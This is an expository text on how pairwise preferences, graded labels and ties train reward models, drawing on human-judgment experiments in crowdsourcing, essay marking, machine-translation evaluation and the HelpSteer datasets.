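A developer can also add a tie parameter to the model. In 1967 Rao and Kupper proposed that judges declare a tie when the difference they perceive is below some threshold α. The chance that A wins is then σ(gap − α), the chance that B wins is σ(−gap − α), and the rest is the chance of a tie. Davidson's 1970 model makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. Unlike Rao and Kupper's model, it keeps the Bradley–Terry odds between A and B when there is a winner. Chen and colleagues set both parameters so that equal outputs tie half the time. At a gap of 2, the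 Rao–Kupper model then predicts a tie in 25% of comparisons and Davidson's in 39%. When they built either model into DPO, adding tied pairs did not cause the loss of quality they had seen with ordinary DPO.

### Graded and tied labels in theory and practice

The loss for half labels also accepts finer grades, such as 0.8 for "slightly better". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) works out when this is justified. It assumes that a label equals, on average, the share of the population that prefers A. If 80% of people prefer A, yes-or-no labels should equal 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. Labels that allow ties could equal 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in the other 40%. Both sets average 0.8, but allowing ties lowers the variance from 0.16 to 0.06.

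With unlimited data, graded and yes-or-no labels train the same reward model, because only the average label affects the expected loss. With limited data, graded labels have an advantage because they vary less. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove that graded labels never have a higher *Rademacher complexity* than yes-or-no labels. Rademacher complexity measures how easily a type of model can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter limit on how much worse the model can do on new data than on its training data. The theorem does not guarantee higher accuracy in any particular case.

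To test the theory, they used a large reward model to simulate labels and trained two small reward models on them. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models that differed from the training data, finer labels helped considerably:

| Labels | Accuracy, Llama model (1B parameters) | Accuracy, Gemma model (2B parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
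| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the differences were less than one percentage point.

The results for ties were less clear. Liu, Pan and colleagues kept the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share with half labels. When 25% to 75% of pairs were ties, accuracy on the original dataset rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points. On RewardBench, the change ranged from a 1.2-point drop to a 1.7-point gain, with no steady pattern. When every pair was a tie, the models failed completely, because giving every output the same score fits such data perfectly.

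The simulated labels satisfied the assumption about averages by design, but an annotator who writes "slightly better" may have no particular percentage in mind. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. They also argue against tie parameters, because a reward model does not need to predict ties and each extra grade would add another parameter to tune.

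That last objection is weaker if the model learns the parameters from the data. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divide the range of possible score gaps into bands, one for each grade, with a band for ties around zero, and learn the boundaries along with the scores. They compared this method with three losses that use strength of preference in simpler ways. Their best version had the highest average score in 7 of 12 tests, so the method helps in some settings but not all.

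### How yes-or-no labels yield distances

A yes-or-no label contains no measure of size, yet the trained model produces scores with definite gaps between them. The gaps come from disagreement. Suppose that 100 judges compare A with B and 75 prefer A. The 75 labels for A each widen the gap with a weight of 1 − σ(gap), while the 25 labels for B each narrow it with a weight of σ(gap). The two forces balance when σ(gap) = 0.75, which gives:

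gap = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

If 90 out of 100 judges prefer A, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.2. If 99 do, it is about 4.6. An even split gives a gap of zero.

In DPO, the same disagreement determines how far the language model should move from the reference model. Chen and colleagues show that, in the ideal case, training multiplies the model's odds of producing the preferred response over the rejected one by the judges' odds raised to the power 1/β. If 75% of judges prefer A to B, their odds are 3 to 1. With β = 0.7, the trained model's odds of producing A over B should be 4.8 times the reference model's. With β = 0.1, the factor is 3 to the power 10, or about 59,000.

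If all 100 judges prefer A, no finite gap is best, just as an output that wins every comparison has no finite estimate. The final gap then depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large scores, not on the judges. The same can happen with a whole dataset. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model fits every one of its graded labels, scaling up all the scores and boundaries by the same factor always reduces the loss further. They add a penalty to keep the boundaries from growing forever. They also report that the average size of the score gap on pairs the reward model got wrong fell from 3.8 to 0.5. Some of this fall may reflect a smaller scale, since nothing in the data fixes the scale of a model that fits well.

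Most real datasets have only one label for each pair, so they don't show what share of judges prefer A. The model has to pool similar pairs. If answers that cite a source beat otherwise similar answers that don't in 75% of pairs, the model can learn that citing a source raises an answer's score by about 1.1 units. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a measure of how well reward models learn distances between answers, notes that a Bradley–Terry model may learn significant information about distance from yes-or-no labels in this way.

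The distances also depend on how careful the judges are, because the model measures quality relative to the judges' inconsistency. Suppose every attentive judge prefers A to B, but 10% of judges click at random. A then wins 95% of the votes, and the fitted gap is about 2.9. If only 2% click at random, A wins 99% and the gap is 4.6, although A and B have not changed.

### What order cannot supply

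Same-prompt pairs, like any disconnected set of comparisons, don't determine a zero point or how one prompt's scores relate to another's. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also doesn't change which model is best under a drift penalty. A high score therefore shows only that a response is better than other possible responses to that prompt, not that it is good.

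Whether a 3 on one prompt is better than a 2 on another therefore depends on how the network happens to generalize. Judges could supply this missing information by comparing responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. However, their judge was another reward model, which can score any response to any prompt. A person might find it hard to compare responses as different as a recipe and a proof.

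Order also doesn't reveal the size of a gain, and vote shares measure it only indirectly. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use this contrast in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to show that near-unanimous votes can hide a large difference in importance. The same problem arises between people, since a 60–40 vote for A looks the same whether A slightly annoys the minority or seriously harms it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that populations with different total welfare can produce the same pairwise data.

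No set of scores can fit a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because A would have to score higher than itself. With one label for each pair, the pairwise loss is lowest when all three scores are equal, because each output wins once and loses once. Three ties would produce the same scores, so the fitted scores don't show that the judges had a clear preference in each pair.

Cycles can arise even if every judge is consistent. Suppose one third of judges rank the outputs A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of judges then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

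A single score can also contradict a majority when there is no cycle. Suppose that 60% of judges rank the outputs A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, and A wins 60% of its comparisons. But B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%. If judges compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* proves a general version of this result, that without a drift penalty, training on Bradley–Terry rewards selects the *Borda winner*, the output with the highest average win rate.

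Restricting the form of the reward model can make it score B above A even when every judge prefers A. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes proofs that this can happen, even after optimal training, when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The weights have to fit all the pairs at once, so a good fit on other pairs can outweigh the unanimous preference for A.

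### Whether training needs magnitudes as well as order

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that receives only "better" or "worse" labels for responses to the same prompt can always find the model a developer would most prefer. Their proof uses two models that differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to a medical question, and model 2 gives the better response to a request for a poem. One developer cares more about medicine and another about poetry, but both would label every pair identically. The method must therefore give them the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

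Such trade-offs occur in practice. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation pairs through a DPO run and found that the loss rose on 27% of them, although the average loss fell.

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. This is still a comparison, but it also measures the strength of the preference, in a unit that is common across prompts. Five annotators gave such values for more than 25,000 pairs, which reportedly took 6–10% longer than picking a winner. Whitfill and Slocum then changed DPO so that the gap between two responses had to match the stated payment, and they call the result *cardinal DPO*.

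The evidence for cardinal DPO is encouraging but mixed. In one experiment, annotators compared two models that differed on only three prompts, and also judged the individual responses. Cardinal DPO favoured the model the annotator preferred in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for ordinary DPO. In a full training run on the payment data, the two methods chose the preferred response about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. Cardinal DPO did better when larger payments counted for more, at 56.7% against 52.8%, but ordinary DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 66.7% against 55.6%. Cardinal DPO therefore seems to put more weight on important differences instead of improving accuracy everywhere.

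Whitfill and Slocum also claim that the payments contradict the Bradley–Terry model because the distribution of payments across pairs does not follow a logistic curve. This objection is weak because the model assumes a logistic curve for the errors in judging a given pair, not for the sizes of the gaps between different pairs.

Sun and colleagues had earlier argued the opposite, that a reward model only has to rank outputs correctly, a property called *order consistency*. They tested reward models by generating 500 responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Their argument is correct for this use, since scores of 1, 2 and 3 lead to the same choice as scores of 1, 2 and 300. They also replaced the pairwise loss with a classifier that takes one response and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier generally chose better responses than the Bradley–Terry model,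 except when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

The two arguments differ mainly in what they assume a developer can choose. If a model could give the best response to every prompt, the order of the responses would be enough to identify that model. In the example with medicine and poetry, a third model that gave the better response in both cases would satisfy both developers. Whitfill and Slocum's result applies when no such model is available because the network is too small, the training too short or the drift penalty too strong. These limits are common in training, so magnitudes usually matter.

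| Use of the scores | What the scores must get right |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses to one prompt | The order of those responses |
| Training a model with a drift penalty | Differences, in the same unit for every prompt |
| Choosing between models that are better on different prompts | Differences, in the same unit for every prompt |
| Deciding whether a response is good enough to use | Differences and a zero point |

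With a drift penalty, reward magnitudes matter even for a single prompt. If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and β is 1, a reward gap of 1 makes the better response 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 3 makes it 20 times as likely. Some methods avoid using the reward model's gaps by rewarding each response with its win rate, but a win rate is also a magnitude, and it depends on which responses it is measured against.

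An experiment with image generators suggests that order provides much of the benefit of training on scores. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) compared training on automatic scores for groups of images with training on only the identity of the best image in each group. The best image alone kept a substantial part of the improvement, but the full scores did better on all five measures. Some of that difference may also come from order, because identifying only the best image discards the ranking of the others.

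Asking for exact magnitudes may be unnecessary. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) suggests asking only whether a preference is strong or weak, which is easier for people than giving a number and is already recorded in many datasets. Both this method and willingness to pay measure only differences, so neither supplies a zero point. To learn whether the best of several answers is good enough to use, a developer needs an absolute judgment of at least one of them, or a comparison with an answer already known to be acceptable.

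## Experiments in which people either score or compare

In theory, the choice between scoring and comparing depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is, which only experiments on people can measure. A clean design randomly assigns people to score or compare the same items, so that neither kind of judgment influences the other. To count errors, researchers also need items with known answers, such as the distance between two cities.

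### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In each experiment, they randomly assigned 100 workers to either score items or compare them, and paid each worker 20 cents. Workers who scored gave a number for each item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. Workers who compared saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger value, such as the older person.

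To count errors the same way for both groups, the researchers turned the scores into pairs by comparing each worker's answers to consecutive questions. They counted a tie as half an error, so a worker who guessed would be wrong about 50% of the time.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between American cities (16) | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
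| Areas of circles (25) | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes (10) | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages of people in photographs (10) | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph (8) | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of images to the search "Internet" (20) | 22%* | 27%* | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines (10) | 29%* | 31%* | 251 s | 342 s |

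*These tasks have no correct answers, so the figure is the rate at which workers disagreed with one another.

Direct comparisons did better than comparisons derived from scores in every row. Differences in how harshly workers score cannot explain this, because each derived pair came from two scores by the same worker. The workers who compared must have used information that the scores did not record. The gap was largest for city distances, where the order of a worker's own estimates was barely better than guessing.

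The size of the advantage varied widely. With about 50 workers in each group, a gap as small as the one for taglines could easily be due to chance. Both groups did badly on spelling. People who compared two paragraphs spent about a quarter as long on the task as people who counted mistakes, so they probably judged at a glance. These times are for the whole task, though, so they also depend on the number of judgments.

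### Pooling five workers

Developers usually combine judgments from several people, so Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method recovers the true values from a small group's combined judgments. They used the spelling, distance and piano tasks. The other four were unsuitable because they had no correct answers, gave each worker different items, or did not link all the items through comparisons.

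The researchers repeated the test 100 times, each time picking five workers at random from each group. They fitted Thurstone's model to the comparisons and a standard model with normally distributed noise to the scores. They rescaled the estimates and the true values to run from −1 to 1, which supplied the zero point and range that comparisons lack. They measured success by the average squared error and by *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

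| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Kendall's tau, comparing | Kendall's tau, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |

Comparing had half the squared error of scoring on distances. On spelling, scoring had the lower error by only 0.008, a negligible gap given standard deviations across the 100 repetitions of 0.12 for comparing and 0.21 for scoring. The gap on piano notes was also small relative to standard deviations of about 0.3. Distances are therefore the only task where comparing clearly gave better estimates of the values.

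On the spelling task, comparing produced fewer errors per judgment than scoring, 40% against 46%, but the two methods gave about equally good estimates because the counts also recorded how far apart two paragraphs were. Comparing still gave the better order, so the right method for a single task can depend on whether the developer needs an order or values.

Comparing also took less time than counting for the same number of workers. At the median times, five people comparing paragraphs needed 12 minutes in total, and five people counting mistakes needed 44. A developer who pays by the hour could have hired about 18 people to compare for the cost of five to count, and the extra workers might have put comparing clearly ahead instead of nearly tied.

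### Matters of taste and opinion

When a task has no correct answer, researchers often measure agreement instead of accuracy. Agreement shows whether a method gives repeatable results, but not whether the preferred output is better. If workers disagree less when they compare taglines than when they score them, comparing may be less noisy, but the workers may also share a bias. For example, if everyone prefers the shorter of two taglines when they see them together, agreement will be high whether or not short taglines sell the product.

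In studies of personal taste, researchers can ask people which result matches their own opinion. Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, had 600 crowd workers judge ten popular paintings in three ways. Each worker rated every painting from one to five stars, scored every painting with any positive whole number, and chose between the paintings in all 45 pairs, with no ties allowed. One hundred workers followed each of the six possible orders of the three methods. The researchers then showed each worker the three resulting rankings, unlabeled, and asked how well each one reflected the worker's preferences.

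| Method | Average rating of the resulting ranking (out of 5) | Workers who preferred this ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 4.30 | 243 |
| Stars | 3.89 | 107 |
| Free numbers | 3.74 | 98 |

Workers tended to favour the ranking from whichever method they had used last, but the ranking from pairs got the most votes in all six orders. The coarseness of stars can't fully explain why pairs won, because free numbers did slightly worse than stars even though they can separate ten paintings and five star levels cannot. Many workers wrote that choosing and adjusting a scale was hard because they had to remember all their earlier ratings.

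The comparison favored pairs in one respect: each painting appeared in nine pairs but got only one star rating, so noise in the choices had more chance to average out. Each choice was quick, but all 45 took longer than either kind of rating. Checco and Demartini estimate that a system that chose its pairs well would take about as long as the other methods, but they did not test whether it would keep the same advantage.

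Another common way to collect opinions is a majority vote. Three people might each say whether a comment is toxic, and the label is the answer that at least two of them gave. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) tested majority voting against comparisons in a simulation with 512 items of known true value and 100 raters. The simulated raters differed in how they perceived each item and in how strong a quality had to be before they would say "yes". The *Elo system*, a rating method from chess, turned the comparisons into scores by moving points from the loser of each comparison to the winner, with more points moved when the result was a surprise.

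With equal numbers of votes and comparisons, comparing did better when raters had very different thresholds, because a threshold is a form of severity and so cancels in a comparison. The two methods were about equal when raters differed mainly in how they perceived the items, or when some answered at random. With more comparisons, comparing outperformed voting, but in most of these tests the votes stayed at three per item. When the researchers also added votes, in a case with widely varying thresholds, comparing still did better, by a slightly smaller margin.

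The simulation also included a feature that should not have affected the labels, such as the race of the person in a profile picture. The raters were biased against items with this feature. Both methods reproduced the bias, but comparisons reproduced less of it.

We can infer little about human perception from these results, because each simulated rater used the same impressions to vote and to compare. The simulation therefore could not include the benefit that Shah and colleagues found, which is that people notice some differences only when they see both items. Majority voting is also a weak baseline, because it treats two votes out of three the same as three out of three. Averaging graded scores would have been a stronger one.

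Narimanzadeh and colleagues did recruit people, but to study how many comparisons a larger set of items needs. For each of the 820 possible pairs of 41 Twitter conversations about climate change, two workers said which conversation showed more disagreement. The researchers then checked how well random subsets of these answers reproduced the result of the full set. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew roughly in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. At that rate, going from 500 items to 1,000 would require about 2.2 times as many comparisons, while the number of possible pairs would grow about fourfold. The test shows how quickly the method settles on an answer, but it can't show whether the answer is right because the benchmark came from the same workers' comparisons.

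### Why people find isolated judgments hard

Psychologists noticed long before crowdsourcing that people are much better at telling two things apart than at identifying one thing alone. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) describes experiments in which listeners heard one tone at a time and had to identify it from a known set. They made no mistakes with two or three tones and few with four, but many with five or more. However many tones the set contained, their answers carried at most about 2.5 bits of information, which is enough to identify about six equally likely tones without error.

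Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, review evidence that people struggle to identify tones even when they can distinguish every neighbouring pair perfectly, so the limit does not come from their hearing. Similar limits exist for tastes, smells, lengths and colours. Spacing the items further apart hardly helps. In one experiment, widening the range of the tones from 420–563 Hz to 363–652 Hz had almost no effect on performance. Listeners can identify two tones almost perfectly when those are the only options, but they find the same tones much harder to identify as part of a larger set.

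People's answers also shift toward the previous item and slightly away from items further back. Stewart and colleagues propose that people judge each item by comparing it with the previous one, without storing a fixed scale in memory. Participants in these experiments learn the correct answer after each attempt, so according to the model, a listener who has just learned that the last tone was number 4 and hears the next as two steps higher answers 6.

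If this account is right, an absolute score is partly a comparison with whatever the rater judged before. A mediocre essay would get a higher mark after a brilliant one than after a poor one. Showing the items to each rater in a different random order stops this effect from consistently favouring any item, but the effect still adds noise to the scores. With direct comparisons, the developer can choose the reference point and show every rater the same one.

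Psychologists still dispute the model, though not the finding that identification is hard. Scott Brown, Marley and Lacouture objected in 2007 that it failed to predict their finding that accuracy rises after a large jump between items. Stewart's reply, *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, showed that the model does predict a rise when fitted to individual trials, but a smaller one than they had observed. Later experiments in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* are also evidence against the model. The tasks are very different from judging chatbot answers, which vary in many ways at once and come without feedback. The research makes it plausible that people find comparing easier, but we can't predict from it how much easier.

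### Comparative judgement in schools

Some teachers and exam boards have replaced marking with *comparative judgement*. Judges see two pieces of student work at a time and choose the better one, and software turns the choices into a scale, usually with the Bradley–Terry model or a similar one. The main practical objection is the number of comparisons required, and *Scale Separation Reliability* notes that people have considered the method inefficient since its early days in assessment.

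*Adaptive comparative judgement* tries to reduce this work by pairing essays whose estimated qualities are close, since near-ties are the most informative for estimating quality. Its supporters have often reported higher reliability than conventional marking achieves. They usually measure this with *scale separation reliability*, the share of the variation in the estimated qualities that is real and not error:

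reliability = (variance of the estimates − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimates

If the estimates have a variance of 1 and the average squared standard error is 0.18, the reliability is 0.82. This calculation needs no outside check on the essays, but it works only if the standard errors capture all the error in the estimates.

Adaptive pairing breaks that condition. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce reliabilities above 0.8 from completely random choices. Suppose all the essays are equally good. Some win their first comparison by luck, and the software then tends to pair winners with winners and losers with losers. Few later comparisons test whether the early winners are really better than the early losers, so the accidental gap between them survives, and the reliability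 formula counts it as real variation.

The same problem occurs with real essays. In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) compared an adaptive study of English essays with a non-adaptive one. They also collected comparisons of every possible pair within a subset of the essays.

| Choice of pairs | Reported reliability |
|---|---|
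| Adaptive | 0.97 |
| Every possible pair, for some of the essays | 0.82 |
| Non-adaptive | 0.70 |

The non-adaptive scale had the lowest reliability but agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for different ones. These marks are an imperfect measure of quality, but they come from outside the comparison process, so adaptive pairing cannot inflate agreement with them in the same way. The reliability of 0.97 therefore seems to reflect the choice of pairs more than the accuracy of the scale.

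Software providers responded to the criticism. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest platform, stopped investigating an adaptive system of its own. Researchers also measure what Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, call split-halves reliability. They divide the judges into two groups, build a separate scale from each group's choices and check how well the scales agree. This tests whether different judges would reach the same order, which is closer to what a school needs to know.

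### Translation: one at a time or side by side

WMT, an annual conference that evaluates machine translation systems, has changed how its evaluators judge translations several times (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*). In 2006 evaluators used five-point scales. In 2007 they began ranking several translations at once, hoping for better agreement. By 2016 they were scoring translations from 0 to 100. These scores were reliable with 15 or more judgments per item, but they later ranked good human translations below machine output. In 2021 WMT introduced a method in which experts mark each error with its type and severity, and a formula turns the errors into a score.

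Song and colleagues tested three versions of expert evaluation. Annotators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, or saw two translations and chose the better one, with a tie allowed. The researchers used news texts translated from Chinese to English and from English to German, and picked five pairs of systems close in quality for each language pair. The same three professional translators judged each translation in all three ways.

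| Result | One at a time | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on which is better, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement on which is better, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked in the same place, Chinese–English | 26.8% | 67.5% | not applicable |
| Shared errors marked in the same place, English–German | 45.1% | 78.7% | not applicable |
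| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

Agreement (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) rose in every side-by-side condition, but mostly by small amounts. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement for experts was not significant. In both side-by-side conditions, annotators agreed most on the shortest texts, which fits the idea that comparing is harder when people must hold two long texts in mind.

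Consistency improved much more. When two translations contained the same error, annotators who saw them separately often marked it in only one. This creates a false difference in score, which helps explain why separate marking produced the fewest ties. A method that produces fewer ties doesn't necessarily have higher resolution, because some of the differences may be noise.

Part of the gain in consistency may have come from practice. The same annotators marked translations separately in 2023 and judged them side by side in 2024. Consistency also rose between translations that nobody had seen together, from 26.8% to 46.9% for Chinese–English and from 45.6% to 63.5% for English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing sharpened the annotators' standards in general, but another year of experience could have had the same effect. Either explanation accounts for only about half of the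 improvement, since the rest appeared only when both translations were on the screen.

Side-by-side viewing could also distort the scores by making a translation look worse next to a good one. In the study's one small check of this, annotators marked the English–German output of one GPT-4 system twice, each time next to a different translation, and the scores were nearly the same, −0.29 and −0.31. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) describes another way to improve evaluation, in which an annotator revises an existing set of marked errors instead of starting from scratch. This keeps absolute scores and doesn't require a second translation to compare against.

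For ranking whole systems, choosing the better of two translations was competitive and cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. It found a statistically significant difference in eight of the ten system pairs, compared with six for each kind of error marking. All three methods gave the same order in nine pairs. In the tenth, choosing reversed the order that both kinds of error marking gave, but the difference it found was not significant. Annotators declared a tie in 37% of their choices for that pair, so the coarse answer scale may have hidden a small difference.

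Because no independent ranking of these systems exists, Song and colleagues could not establish which method was right. They could measure whether annotators agreed and treated the same error consistently, and how much the work cost, but not whether the extra differences annotators found by choosing were real improvements in translation or features they notice only when they see two texts side by side.

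## The same outputs rated and compared

Some preference datasets contain both grades and comparisons for the same answers, so researchers can check where the two disagree. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia added preferences to HelpSteer2, a set of graded answers. Annotators had six options, from "slightly better" to "much better" for either answer, and could also mark both as invalid.

Preferences correlated strongly (0.90) with differences in helpfulness grades, but annotators who give both judgments in one sitting will probably try not to contradict themselves. Pairs with equal grades are a better test of whether comparing adds anything, and annotators still preferred one answer in 45.5% of them.

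### Preferences between equally graded answers

The grades are broad enough to hide differences in quality. On the 0-to-4 scale in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a 3 means that an answer is "mostly helpful" but has "some room for improvement". An answer with one clumsy sentence and an answer that leaves out a useful step could both get a 3.

However, some of the 45.5% must be chance, because annotators had to choose one output over the other. The final label for each pair is the rounded average of the three most similar choices, and any result other than zero counts as a preference. Suppose that three annotators see no difference and each pick one of the two "slightly better" options at random. All three pick the same option a quarter of the time. With five annotators guessing this way, at least three always pick the same option, so the final label is always a preference. Each pair had three to five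 annotators, so chance could account for a large part of the 45.5%.

The guidelines also created some preferences by telling annotators to choose the shorter of two answers they considered otherwise tied. Annotators who follow this rule will agree with one another even if none of them thinks the shorter answer is more helpful. A "slightly better" label could also come from formatting or clarity alone.

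HelpSteer2 annotators graded each answer with the other answer to the same prompt in view. *Poolwise* (2026), an evaluation of reward models, reports a correlation of −0.08 between the two answers' helpfulness grades. Grades that judged each answer on its own should be positively correlated, because both answers to an easy question tend to be good and the same lenient or severe annotators graded both. Complexity grades in the same data had a correlation of 0.65. Annotators probably graded helpfulness partly by contrast with the other answer, so the dataset may understate the difference between comparing answers and grading them in isolation.

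### How filtering raised the agreement

Wang and colleagues raised agreement, measured by *weighted kappa*, from 0.489 to 0.843 by keeping only the three most similar choices for each pair and dropping the 10% of pairs where even those differed by more than two points. Weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Also dropping the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero raised kappa to 0.878. Nobody judged any pair a second time, so the whole increase came from selection.

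The same filter would make random choices look reliable. If three annotators chose among the six options at random, their agreement beyond chance would be zero, but the filter would keep 28% of the pairs, and kappa among those would be about 0.8. With five random annotators, the filter would keep every pair, because at least three choices always favour the same answer and those differ by at most two points. A kappa of 0.878 after filtering is therefore weak evidence of how well people agree.

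Averaging improves reliability without this problem. If the annotators' errors are independent, averaging three choices with a kappa of 0.489 gives a reliability of about 0.74, which is a fairer estimate for the labels than 0.878.

Filtering helped training. The best reward model before a final adjustment scored 93.7 on RewardBench, the standard test at the time. The score fell to 92.7 when the researchers restored the pairs with wide disagreement, and to 92.3 when they also used every annotation. The discarded judgments apparently contained more noise than useful information for this test. But RewardBench has one correct choice for each pair, so it cannot show whether filtering also removed legitimate differences of opinion.

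### Reward models trained on matched data

To compare scores with preferences, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on both kinds of label for the same set of prompts and answers, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One kind of model, a *regression* model, learned to predict the helpfulness grade. The others learned from preferences, using either the plain pairwise loss or one of two losses that include the strength of the preference:

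margin loss = −log σ(gap − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(gap)

Here the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the other's, and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin loss trains the model toward a wider gap when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss counts a "much better" pair three times.

| Score gap | Label | Plain loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
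|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Much better | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −3 | Slightly better | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 |
| −3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss treats one step of preference as one unit of reward, although the labels don't determine how much reward a step is worth. The scaled loss avoids this assumption but changes what the scores mean. If annotators rate answer type A slightly better in 75 comparisons and type B much better in 25, and each "much better" label counts three times as much, the two sides have equal total weight and the fitted gap is zero. The plain loss would give a gap of about 1.1 in favor of A.

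| Training data and method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Grades, regression | 93.0 |
| Preferences, plain loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Grades, then preferences with the scaled loss | 93.7 |
| Grades, then pairs derived from the grades with the scaled loss | 92.9 |
| The 93.7 model after extrapolation | 94.1 |

Finer labels alone did not produce a better model. The preferences separated many answers with equal grades, yet the plain pairwise loss did worse than regression on the grades, probably because it did not account for how much better the preferred answer was. The scaled loss did almost as well as regression. Extrapolation, which moves the model's parameters further in the direction training had moved them, added another 0.4 points.

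Training the regression model further on direct preferences raised its score from 93.0 to 93.7. In the most useful control, training it instead on pairs derived from its own grades left it at 92.9. So the extra training alone did not cause the improvement, and the preferences seem to have contained information that the grades lacked.

The evidence is weak because the differences are small and the researchers used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report. With 2,985 test pairs, a score near 93 has a sampling error of roughly half a point. Scoring the models on the same pairs makes comparisons between them more precise, but picking the best version of each inflates the scores.

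A second experiment tested the same question with DPO. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts with an AI judge, a model trained on direct preferences scored 52.8 and one trained on derived pairs scored 47.7, both below the starting model's 55.7. On AlpacaEval, training on direct preferences raised the score from 38.1 to 40.4, while training on derived pairs lowered it to 32.6.

### Later datasets and reward models

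These RewardBench scores are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by largely the same Nvidia team, called the test "no longer relevant" because the best models scored above 95% and some questions contained clues to which response was preferred. In the maths questions, for example, the preferred and rejected responses formatted their final answers differently.

The model that had scored 94.1 on RewardBench got 70.7% overall on RM-Bench, a harder test. It got 92.2% on pairs where style favoured the better answer, but only 48.0% on pairs where the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The model had learned to rely heavily on style, which RewardBench had not revealed.

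HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 pairs, many of them judged by specialists in science, programming and 13 languages other than English. With the same scaled loss, the best model trained on part of this data reached 82.4% on RM-Bench. The new labels explain less than half of the improvement over 70.7%, because a newer starting model trained on the older preference data, with a slightly different procedure, reached 77.3%.

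The new data also cast doubt on what strength labels measure. In three of the four parts, annotators mostly rated one response "better", while in the multilingual part their judgments clustered near the middle. The team suggests that the company supplying annotators for those three parts may have trained them to give stronger judgments. But that company also supplied the annotators for the 2024 dataset, where preferences clustered near the middle too. The team's other explanation, that the multilingual prompts were easier, fits better because those prompts came from the same source as the 2024 ones. Under either explanation, "much better" may mean different things in different datasets, which is a problem for any loss that uses it as a number.

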